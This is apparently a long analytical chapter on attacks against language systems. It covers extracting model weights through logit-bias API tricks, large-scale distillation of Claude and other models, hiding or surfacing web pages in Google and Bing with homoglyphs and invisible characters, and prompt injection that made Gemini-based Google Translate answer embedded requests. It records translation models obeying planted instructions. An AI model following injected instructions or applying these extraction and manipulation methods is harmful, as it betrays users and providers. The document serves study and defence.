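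The outsider also learns that token 3's score is always the sum of the scores of tokens 1 and 2, and that token 4's is always twice token 1's minus token 2's. These rules give the outsider the matrix W, except for which internal coordinates the model uses. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attacker could determine those coordinates from the scores of a standard transformer.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. The researchers used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the variation drops sharply to almost nothing. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the number of significant directions grew with each query until it reached 2,048.

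No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used it to raise four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. They took each token's difference from the reference and corrected for the bias, which gave them four true scores per query, and repeated this across the vocabulary.

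| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers deleted the data afterwards. They recovered one layer, saw no obvious way to reach the others, and thought that learning this layer had no immediate practical consequences. A competitor would find a copy of the kind Wallace and colleagues made far more useful. The experiment matters more as proof that an outsider could extract exact parameters through a commercial interface for the price of a meal.

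At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak, and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 and the cost of learning it at under $1,000. Withholding a model's width does little to protect it when anyone can measure it through the same interface.

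### What OpenAI and Google took away

Both companies changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. OpenAI's customers noticed in March 2024. In the company forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer found that the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported log probabilities. The developer had been using the bias to restrict the top probabilities to a few chosen tokens, and asked for a workaround. In another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a user explained that the old behaviour had let researchers work out model parameters.

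After this fix, the attack needed more queries but was still possible. With log probabilities, the best method took a quarter of a query per score. Carlini and colleagues showed that they could also reconstruct the scores from only the top-scoring token, by adjusting the bias until a different token scored highest. This took 3.7 queries per score.

Their other proposals would also have drawbacks for customers. Developers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a required format, so removing it would break their products. Adding random noise would make the scores less useful. A provider could cap the number of biased queries for any one prompt, but it would have to track every customer's queries, which threatens customers' privacy. The least intrusive idea is to mislead the attacker by adding a few hundred false dimensions filled with faint noise. Carlini and colleagues made a small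 model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024 without materially changing its predictions.

Withdrawing log probabilities altogether would also make it harder for customers to detect unannounced changes to a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that uses log probabilities to do this. The test worked almost as well with single-token prompts as with longer ones, and it was orders of magnitude cheaper than the alternatives. But short lists of scores still leak information. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers used only the top 20 scores to predict, with better than chance accuracy, details that the query had not asked about.

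### Copying on an industrial scale

Since 2025, providers have complained mainly about distillation by competitors. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models around the release of R1 in early 2025. A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes out before its answer, and it makes better training material than the answer alone. Google soon stopped showing Gemini's traces to users, probably for fear of the same thing.

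Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending more than 16 million exchanges to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

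Individual requests looked harmless, such as Anthropic's example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with complete reasoning, which any business might send. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic responded with automatic detection and stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the programmes that fraudsters had abused most. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this general difficulty as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

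OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The News reported that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees use third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to questions about the memo.

Three US security agencies went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. China rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because the providers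 hold the account records that link the traffic to particular companies. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American companies also face widespread accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

The agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. Wallace and colleagues had the same idea in 2020, but the agencies' version limits the damage to suspected accounts. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and might never find out. The agencies also warn that copiers already test the quality of answers to detect such measures.

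Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stopped returning their models' reasoning in readable form, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that outsiders could still recover it from all three.

Anthropic has since restricted its interface further. Customers' software sends encrypted reasoning back to Anthropic with each new message, and it could previously change the earlier conversation when doing so. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new rule: a request that changes the earlier conversation fails unless the customer lets the interface discard the reasoning. The rule applied at first to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and it covers every account that uses the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepts that developers had legitimate reasons for these edits, such as shortening a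 long conversation or changing the available tools, and it offers other ways to do both.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that harvested data had fallen by around 90% to 99%, based on early evidence. The company mistakenly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Some of the burden falls on customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. Several developers had to rewrite their software. Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic and does not know how long the defences will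 hold against new techniques.

The fall of 90% to 99% applies to reasoning, but Claude's final answers still reach every customer in readable form. Wallace and colleagues built their copies from this kind of output. Copiers can get these answers without accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that some buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, and a provider can hardly prevent this by changing its interface.

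## Altered spellings that hide or surface pages in Google and Bing

An attacker who has found a sentence that Google mistranslates still needs someone to submit it. Search engines make it easier to reach strangers, because anyone can publish a web page and wait for people to search for it. The two groups that had attacked translators with invisible characters in 2021 worked together to test this. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) altered the stored characters of web pages and search queries and measured how the results from Google and Bing changed.

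### A fake drug with its own search results

In the paper's example, a fraudster called Eve promotes an unproven drug. She builds several websites praising it and alters its name the same way throughout, for instance by replacing one Latin letter with its Cyrillic look-alike. She asks the search engines to index the sites. Once they have, she posts about the drug on social media, using the same altered name.

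Alice copies the drug's name from the post and pastes it into a search engine to check the claims. The search engine compares stored characters, and only Eve's pages contain that exact sequence, so every result on the first page recommends the drug. If Alice had typed the name herself, genuine medical sources would probably have outranked Eve's sites.

Eve can't modify the search engine, doesn't know which one Alice uses, and has no way to push her sites above similar ones. She needs Alice to copy the name or tap on it, because anyone who retypes it searches for the ordinary spelling, but she can tolerate losing those people. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, the researchers' short summary on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that regulators who don't know about the altered spelling are unlikely to find the pages. Regulators might still find the pages by searching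 for the disease, since Eve alters only the drug's name.

In 2021 Boucher and colleagues suggested that a dishonest company could use the same trick on the financial filings it has to publish, altering the characters in the bad news so that the specialist search engines used by stock analysts would miss it. The filing would look normal to anyone who opened it.

The researchers had also searched Google for "The meaning of life", which returned about 990 million results at the time. The same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners, a kind of invisible character, returned none until they disclosed the flaw. Eve would gain little from an empty results page, because she needs the altered query to return her own sites. To test whether it could, the researchers also had to get altered pages into the search engines.

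### Measuring disruption, hiding and surfacing

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues defined three measures. Disruption is the share of the normal results that disappear when someone alters the query. If x is the original query, x′ is the altered one and S(x) is the set of pages on the first page of results for x, then

disruption = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|

The top of the fraction counts the pages that both queries return, and the bottom counts the pages that the original query returns. If the original query returns ten pages and three of them also appear for the altered query, disruption is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the altered query returns the same ten pages in a different order, disruption is 0. Disruption is 1 whether the altered query returns nothing or ten of Eve's pages, so the measure does not show who benefits from the change.

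An altered page's hiding score is 1 if a search for its ordinary title fails to return it among the first results, and 0 otherwise. Its surfacing score is 1 if a query altered in the same way as the page returns it, and 0 otherwise. Averaging each score over many pages gives the share of pages that an alteration hides or surfaces. Eve's scheme requires an alteration that hides pages from ordinary queries and surfaces them for altered ones.

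### A year of getting pages indexed

The researchers copied Simple Wikipedia, an English edition for children and language learners that then had 224,219 articles. They removed the formatting and images and published each article in eight versions, one of them unaltered as a control. Three versions had an invisible character between every two adjacent characters: a zero-width space, a zero-width non-joiner or a zero-width joiner. Another replaced each character with a randomly chosen look-alike. One stored the text backwards behind a right-to-left override, which made it display forwards. The last two added an X followed by a control character that deletes it, either backspace or delete. These two versions showed visible marks in most browsers, so a real attacker would probably avoid them.

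The researchers needed site maps, crawler files, crawl requests and a friendlier domain name to get the site indexed. For Google and Bing, they cut the experiment to 100 random articles, or 800 pages. After a year, Google still had not indexed them all. Bing indexed even fewer, and no version had more than about 70 pages in Bing's index, even though the researchers had put up a second copy of the site and pooled the results. Eve would probably find getting pages indexed easier, because she needs only a few original pages, whereas the test site consisted almost entirely of near-identical copies.

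The researchers sent their queries through the interface each company sold to developers and restricted each search to their own site. To test hiding, they searched one version at a time for each article's ordinary title. To test surfacing, they searched all eight versions together for the altered title. On Google, a page counted as found if it was among the first ten results.

The rates below come from the charts in Boucher's dissertation. The numbers in parentheses are percentage-point differences from the control, the measure used for surfacing in the 2023 paper's summary table.

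| Alteration | Hidden on Google | Surfaced on Google | Hidden on Bing | Surfaced on Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 45% (+6) | 100% | 87% (−11) |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 45% (+6) | 100% | 93% (−5) |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 34% (−5) | 100% | 73% (−25) |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% (+58) | 100% | 71% (−27) |
| Reversed text with override | 100% | 98% (+59) | 79% | 100% (+2) |
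| X and backspace | 100% | 20% (−19) | 60% | 40% (−58) |
| X and delete | 96% | 18% (−21) | 71% | 57% (−41) |

A search for the ordinary title on Google found nearly every page that contained non-joiners or joiners, so Google evidently ignores those two characters. The same search found none of the pages with homoglyphs or reversed text, but a matching altered query returned almost all of them, so either alteration would serve Eve's purpose on Google. Zero-width spaces also hid every page from the ordinary search, but a matching query returned fewer than half of them. Google may treat the zero-width space as a word boundary, because Khmer and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, use it to mark where a word ends. It would then read a title with one between every two letters as a string of one-letter words.

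The control's score of 39% on Google looks odd, because a search for an ordinary title should find the ordinary page. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated the unaltered, non-joiner and joiner versions as duplicates and showed one at random. Their respective scores of 39%, 45% and 34% fit this explanation, since a random choice would give each version about 33%.

Bing almost never matched a query to a page with a different spelling. Ordinary queries missed every page altered with invisible characters or homoglyphs, and most pages with other alterations. Altered queries usually found the page with the same alteration, which suggests that Bing treated each version as different text.

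### Why Bing's surfacing figures are negative

The surfacing figures for Bing in the paper's summary table are differences from a control that scored 98%, so no alteration could have improved on it by more than two points. Six of the seven figures are negative, and according to the caption larger numbers mean more successful attacks, so the attack can appear to have almost always failed on Bing. But homoglyphs, shown as −27, scored 71%, which means Eve's altered query would have found the matching page about seven times in ten.

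Duplicates had pulled the control down to 39% on Google, while the control on Bing was 98%. Reversed text scored 98% on Google, 59 points above the control, but the same score on Bing would have counted as no difference. For homoglyphs, the differences of +58 on Google and −27 on Bing greatly exaggerate the gap between the two search engines, because the underlying rates are 97% and 71%.

In the body of the paper, the researchers go by the underlying rates, calling reversed text, non-joiners and zero-width spaces highly effective against Bing and the other techniques slightly less successful. That is fair for joiners and homoglyphs, but not for backspaces, which surfaced only 40% of pages. They attribute the uneven results to the small number of pages in Bing's index. If Bing had indexed 50 homoglyph pages, a measured rate of 71% would be compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 82%. That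 range is enough to show that the technique worked, but too wide to show whether homoglyphs work better than joiners.

The hiding results are stronger evidence than the surfacing results. A page that doesn't turn up in a search of a hundred pages won't turn up in a search of the whole web. In the surfacing tests, however, each altered page competed only with the rest of the researchers' own site. Eve's pages would compete with everything else a search engine might return for a strange string. The test pages were also altered in every character, while Eve might change only one letter of a name.

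The researchers ran the same tests on Elasticsearch, open-source search software that businesses install to search their own sites and documents. This time they could load every version of all of Simple Wikipedia. Ordinary queries missed almost every altered page. Altered queries found the matching page 99% of the time, except those with a zero-width space between every two letters, which never found it.

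Boucher and colleagues inferred that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries, but it seems more likely that it treats them as gaps between words, as Google does. In one of their additional tests, they put a random number of zero-width spaces into the titles alone. Altered queries found the pages 99% of the time, and ordinary queries never did. If Elasticsearch had ignored the spaces, both kinds of query would have found the pages equally often.

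### Altered questions on the open web

To test the effect beyond their own site, the researchers took 100 questions from a standard dataset, altered each at up to nine random positions, and searched the whole web with them. The table shows the disruption with nine alterations per question.

| Alteration | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% |
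| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% |
| Direction-control characters | 99% | 98% |
| X and delete | 66% | 90% |

These figures agree with the tests on the wiki. Joiners hardly affected Google, while Bing was vulnerable to everything tested. Direction-control characters disrupted results the most, and on Google three of them replaced about 90% of the normal results.

Most of the pages that replaced them were harmless. The altered queries returned 26,404 web addresses, and the most common site was Wikipedia, followed by ResearchGate, where academics share papers. The five altered-looking pages that came up most often all appeared on Bing, for queries with direction-control characters. Four had titles or web addresses broken up into single letters, as in "R_e_l_a_t_i_o_n_s_h_i_p". The fifth was a damaged NASA PDF about aerosols, which Bing returned for 59 different queries.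 Bing had probably split the altered queries into single letters too and looked for matching pages.

An altered query on the open web mostly returns irrelevant pages unless someone has prepared pages for it. The researchers did not check whether any of the results belonged to a real campaign.

### Search chatbots, summaries and plagiarism checks

Microsoft had just added a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to Bing, and Google had released Bard, which it later renamed Gemini. Both answered questions in prose and cited web pages. The researchers gave each chatbot every version of the titles from their wiki, starting a new conversation each time. They compared the cited pages using the disruption measure and the wording using chrF, a score based on how many short runs of characters two texts share. The table shows how much each result differed from the answer to the unaltered title.

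| Alteration | Bing chatbot, sources | Bing chatbot, wording | Bard, sources | Bard, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 23% | 30% | 37% | 61% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 18% | 35% | 28% | 53% |
| Zero-width joiner | 27% | 36% | 23% | 52% |
| Homoglyphs | 93% | 85% | 100% | 88% |
| Reversed text with override | 100% | 92% | 100% | 94% |
| X and backspace | 33% | 39% | 40% | 61% |
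| X and delete | 35% | 40% | 36% | 62% |

Homoglyphs and reversed text changed almost all of the chatbots' output. The smaller changes are harder to interpret because a chatbot can word its answer differently and cite different pages each time someone asks the same question. A 100% change from the control is possible only if the control scored zero disruption, so the researchers probably compared the ordinary answers with themselves instead of asking the same question twice. If so, some of the changes of 18% to 62% may be ordinary variation, which would help explain why joiners altered 23% of Bard's sources but had almost no effect on Google's search results.

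The same team attacked text summarisers, which a search service might use to condense a page. The attacker doesn't know which summariser will read the page, so the attack program begins by altering every character. It then makes 20 copies, removes 250 alterations at random from each, and keeps the copy with the most damaged summary. It repeats this while the summary stays different enough from the true one. On 500 news articles, the similarity between true and attacked summaries was about 0.1 out of 1 for the model the program had used, and below 0.2 for two others. One attacked summary of a story about the director Michelle MacLaren leaving *Wonder Woman* began with her wish to film golden lassos and invisible jets.

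They also tested the plagiarism checker in Grammarly, a popular writing tool, by pasting in 50 quotations by hand. It didn't flag any of the altered versions as copied. A cheat who alters a text this way, like the company with the awkward filing, wants software to miss words that people can read.

### Warnings and normalisation

Boucher and colleagues told the operators of the two commercial search engines about the flaw before publishing, and proposed two repairs. The easier one is a warning. A search engine could use a simple pattern to detect invisible characters, direction controls, deletions and a list of homoglyphs, and highlight them in the search box. Alice would then know that the name she had pasted contained altered characters. However, the warning would also appear for ordinary Persian queries unless the search engine made an exception for the non-joiner. It wouldn't help the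 stock analysts, because they type a normal query and the altered characters are in the document.

The more thorough repair is to normalise the text, much as the 2021 paper recommended for translators and other language software. If a search engine normalised only the queries, Alice's search would become an ordinary one and return genuine medical sources, but Eve's pages would stay hidden from everyone. If it also normalised the pages as it indexed them, regulators could find Eve's sites and analysts could find the bad news.

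Google's results show that a search engine can ignore at least some of these characters at full scale. It matched pages with and without joiners and non-joiners across its own index, and joiners barely affected searches of the whole web. Google may have had reasons other than security, since Persian writers often leave out the non-joiner and ignoring it gives them better results. The researchers had also disclosed an altered query containing the joiner two years earlier, which may have prompted a repair. The rest of the list was still unfixed in 2023.

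Homoglyphs are as hard for search engines to handle as for translation systems. On their website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the researchers warn that a defence designed for English may not suit a multilingual search engine. Boucher suggests converting any word that mixes alphabets to its main alphabet. Discarding such words instead would let attackers remove any word by altering one letter.

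Converting words that mix alphabets wouldn't catch look-alikes within one alphabet. In July 2000, fraudsters registered paypaI.com with a capital I in place of the final l. It would also miss a name whose letters all have Cyrillic look-alikes, if Eve replaced every one.

Web browsers already deal with a version of this problem. They convert addresses with non-English letters into a plain code called Punycode, and most display the code when an address mixes alphabets in a suspicious way. A fake paypal.com with two Cyrillic letters then appears as xn--pypl-53dc.com. Boucher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for systematically replacing characters, but a browser only has to make an odd address noticeable, while a search engine must work out what the writer meant.

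### Repeating the tests today

The experiments tested Google and Bing in early 2023, and both have changed a lot since. Google's AI answers still draw on pages from its ordinary index, so any spelling that the index fails to match could also steer those answers or deprive them of sources. But a current language model often recognises look-alike letters, and might restore the ordinary spelling when it writes its own searches. Only a new test would show which effect is stronger.

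The researchers' code is public, but most of the interfaces it used are closed or about to close. Microsoft retired its Bing Search interfaces on 11 August 2025, and PPC Land (2025) reported that these included Bing Custom Search, which the researchers used for the hiding and surfacing tests. Microsoft recommends a replacement that feeds search results to an AI agent. A tester using it would have to infer from the agent's answer what Bing had returned.

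Google's equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API, no longer accepts new customers. Existing customers must stop using it by 1 January 2027, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, and that deadline still stood in late November 2026, when IO+'s *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (2026) appeared. Google suggests Vertex AI Search for searching up to 50 sites. That would be enough for a test wiki, but Vertex AI Search may not match text the same way as the public search engine.

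Search Engine Journal's *Google Documents Partner-Only API For Full-Web Search Results* describes an interface for searching the whole web, which requires a partner agreement with Google. Google's documentation does not cover how to become a partner or what the service costs.

Anyone can still paste altered queries into the public search pages, as the researchers did with Grammarly. Repeating the hiding and surfacing tests in full would first require getting 800 pages indexed, then running 1,600 searches on each search engine. Google and Microsoft could run the same tests on their own indexes without either obstacle.

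## Instructions hidden in text sent to Google Translate

In February 2026, people found that Google Translate would sometimes answer a question instead of only translating it. They typed the question in a foreign language and added a short English request underneath in ordinary, readable characters.

The answers came from the Gemini version of Translate, which Google had launched in the United States and India on 12 December 2025. Yao listed Chinese and Japanese among its first languages.

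### The discovery and the tests that followed

A Tumblr user called Argumate posted the first screenshots. In one example, the first line of the input was a question in Chinese, "Do you think you are conscious?", and the second was an instruction in English to answer in parentheses within the translation. Translate returned the question in English with "(Yes)" below it. A faithful translation would have kept the second line unchanged, since it was already in English.

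*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a replication on 7 February. The tester used Firefox on Windows, logged into a Google account and connected through Chicago. All of Argumate's examples worked again except a request for an opinion about Google's founders, which the model refused. The question about consciousness got an answer about half the time. The tester then varied the input:

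| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French question, translated into English | Answered |
| Questions about facts, arithmetic, philosophy or the model itself | Answered |
| Request in parentheses, in brackets or with neither | Answered |
| Translation from English into another language | Not answered |
| Request written in French, German or Japanese | Request translated normally |
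| Request on the same line as the question | Not answered |
| Request reworded | Not answered |

The English request may have worked because English was also the target language. A line that needs no translating looks more like a note to the translator than part of the text. This would explain why requests in other languages came back translated. Putting a French request under a Chinese question and translating both into French would test the idea.

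The tester was puzzled that reworded requests failed, and suspected that the original wording resembled instructions from the model's training. But a commenter got the model to write passages of up to 65 words by changing the end of the request. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* also describes a differently worded request that worked. Chance may explain some of the failures. If a request works half the time, two tries will both fail a quarter of the time.

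Other readers of the post had mixed results. One could reproduce the behavior only with automatic language detection, and another could not reproduce it with or without that setting on 10 February. A third got "(Yes)" in desktop Firefox but no answer to the English request when the browser identified itself as a phone. Google probably served different models to different people.

According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), the behaviour appeared only with Advanced mode switched on, not in the older "Classic" mode. In *Google Translate PWNED*, Haines describes putting a similar request under a Japanese question without access to Advanced mode and getting an ordinary translation.

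### What the answers reveal about the model

The tests showed that a model in Advanced mode followed some requests placed in the text. It was almost certainly a general language model, as Google's announcement had implied, but it is much less clear which one.

The model behind Google Translate described itself as a large language model trained by Google. It also claimed to be Gemini 1.5 Pro, but The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* warns that this claim is unreliable. When commenters on LessWrong asked it for the date and the US president, it gave the year as 2023 or 2024 and named Joe Biden. One commenter guessed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that also tends to put the year at 2024. Another suggested a model from Google's open Gemma family. Such answers can't identify the model because they depend on training text that many models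 share.

The post also reported that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether it was conscious and whether it longed to be loved. The tester argued that language models say such things by default, and that companies train their chatbots to deny having feelings. In this view, Translate had exposed the "base model", which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

The model's other answers make its claims of consciousness hard to accept. It also output statements that it had a regular job and a family, was both happy and sad, and spoke no French. Asked about its hair, it returned "My hair is [insert hair color here]." A commenter who speaks Chinese concluded that the model was inventing examples of how someone might reply. That explanation also covers the claims of consciousness.

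### Why a translation model can follow instructions

A general language model reads its task and the user's text as one sequence of tokens, so a request in the text gives it a second instruction. Nothing in the tokens reliably shows who wrote each part.

The problem and the term prompt injection both date from 2022. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) uses a translation service as its example. The developer's prompt is to translate the user's text into French, but that text contains an instruction to do something else.

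Four days before Google's switch to Gemini, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejected the common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no separate channel for data and only ever predicts the "next token".

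Training a model to translate makes translation a much more likely response, but it doesn't create a separate channel for instructions. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that Google trained its open translation models with a fixed prompt wrapped around each text, and recommends using the same prompt afterwards. A model trained this way learns that a translation follows the prompt. If few of the training texts contain requests addressed to the translator, it learns little about how to treat such requests.

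Developers can also tell the model to ignore such requests. The translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) says to treat the source strictly as plain text and follow no instructions inside it. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) used one that forbids answering the message. These warnings help, but the model receives them in the same stream of tokens as the source text.

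Researchers had measured the weakness in translation well before Google's switch. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) put a line before each of 817 factual questions telling the model to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark. Averaged over all the models, the share of questions translated fell from 90% to 63% for German into English, and from 73% to 49% for English into German. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones. To prepare the questions in other languages, they used a model built only for translation, because it had no tendency to answer them. Google's Classic mode probably resists such instructions for the same reason.

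Later that year, in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested the systems entered in an annual translation competition, along with four anonymous commercial services. They had another language model judge whether each output was a translation or an answer. The table shows the share it judged to be answers.

| System | No attack | Told not to translate | Shown a finished translation, then a new task |
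|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The judge made some mistakes, as the results without an attack show. Tuning for translation nearly halved how often the simple request succeeded but helped much less against the fake finished translation.

Newer models also follow instructions hidden in text they are asked to translate. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted questions in documents and gave them to models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 48 configurations. When the task was translation, the models answered the planted question 23.7% of the time on average. Placing the question at the end of the text instead of the start raised the rate by 11.5 percentage points, which fits the finding that a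 request placed below the text worked on Google Translate. However, these texts were translated from English into other languages, and the attack failed in that direction in the LessWrong tests, so that limit may be specific to Google's service.

### Who could be harmed

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides it in outside material, such as an email or document, that the system later processes for someone else. The LessWrong post calls the Translate trick indirect, but everyone who demonstrated it typed the request themselves.

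A user who attacks their own session gets a strange answer and usually harms nobody, since they could have asked Gemini the same question. The Decoder reported that people also used the trick to get content Gemini normally refuses to give.

Hidden instructions are more worrying when the text comes from someone else. Suppose a buyer who reads no Chinese pastes a seller's contract into Translate. An instruction that made Translate report a different price would mislead only the buyer and leave the Chinese terms correct, whereas any Chinese speaker who checked the contract would find a lie in the Chinese terms. This is the same kind of harm as in the payment message whose account number changed in translation.

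This attack would be difficult. The request that worked was in English, so the buyer could read it unless the seller hid it, perhaps in tiny or white type. The public demonstrations got Google Translate to answer questions, and none showed a false translation of a document. Android Central concluded that the flaw didn't seem to cause any real harm.

The LessWrong tester did not try document translation, website translation or the paid interface, where a hidden instruction could reach many readers. An instruction on a web page might affect everyone who translated the page, and a shop that automatically translates foreign reviews might publish whatever an instruction in a review produced. The paid interface uses an older, single-purpose model by default, so the risk to shops applies mainly to those that choose a language model.

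Translate can't read a user's email or send money, so the worst result of an injection is probably a false or offensive translation. Gemini can do far more when it works inside email or on a phone, so injections there are more serious.

### What Google said and what it pays for

Google had not commented publicly when Android Authority reported the behaviour on 9 February, and Android Central also found no public response. Both outlets suggested switching to Classic.

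The LessWrong tester decided not to report the flaw because Google had excluded prompt injections from its AI bug bounty. That is a fair reading of the rules in this case, though the exclusion has limits. The programme, which Google started in October 2025, does not cover prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) or alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report problems with a model's content through the feedback button in each product. Reporting this way also records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need, according to *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025).

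The programme does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak private information, so a prompt injection can qualify if it has one of these effects. Google's examples include a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that emails a summary of someone's messages to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

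Answers in the user's own Translate session clearly fall outside this scope. The contract attack is harder to classify, because a false translation doesn't change an account or leak anything. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* might have covered it before October 2025, when they accepted injections into tools whose responses fed into decisions directly affecting victims. A buyer might well decide to sign a contract because of a translation.

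It is unclear whether the trick still works. The LessWrong tests all date from February 2026, and the failures reported that month could mean that Google had changed something or that some users had a different model. Advanced mode has since spread to more countries, including Japan. In April, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google collects attacks published on social media and blogs, reproduces them and assigns them to staff. If that process extends beyond Google's office products, the company has almost certainly examined the Translate trick.

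### Reducing the risk without removing it

The NCSC and Google agree that prompt injection needs continuing work. David C thinks it may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be, because a language model is "inherently confusable". He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. Gavish wrote that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem you "solve" and move on.

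Google therefore combines several defences in Gemini for Workspace, its office software. Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions and filter them out. Google surrounds the text with reminders that the model should stick to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links, asks the user to confirm risky actions and notifies them when a defence has stopped an attack. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks and on variants it generates from them. Gavish reports that this training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures.

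Some of these layers would not suit a translator. The reminders would carry over easily, and confirmation matters little because Translate takes no actions. A filter that removes instructions would damage ordinary work, since letters, manuals and contracts are full of them. Even a sentence telling the reader to ignore all previous instructions needs translating if it appears in the source. A warning that the text seems to contain instructions for the translator would be more useful, particularly to the buyer with the contract.

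Blocking known wordings is quick, and Google keeps that option for urgent cases. David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. Removing invisible characters would not help either, because the requests consisted of ordinary words.

An attacker can exploit even a low failure rate by trying many wordings. If each had an independent 0.7% chance of working, someone who tried a hundred would succeed at least once about half the time. With a public translator, anyone can make those attempts before sending the text to a victim.

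### Keeping instructions separate from the text

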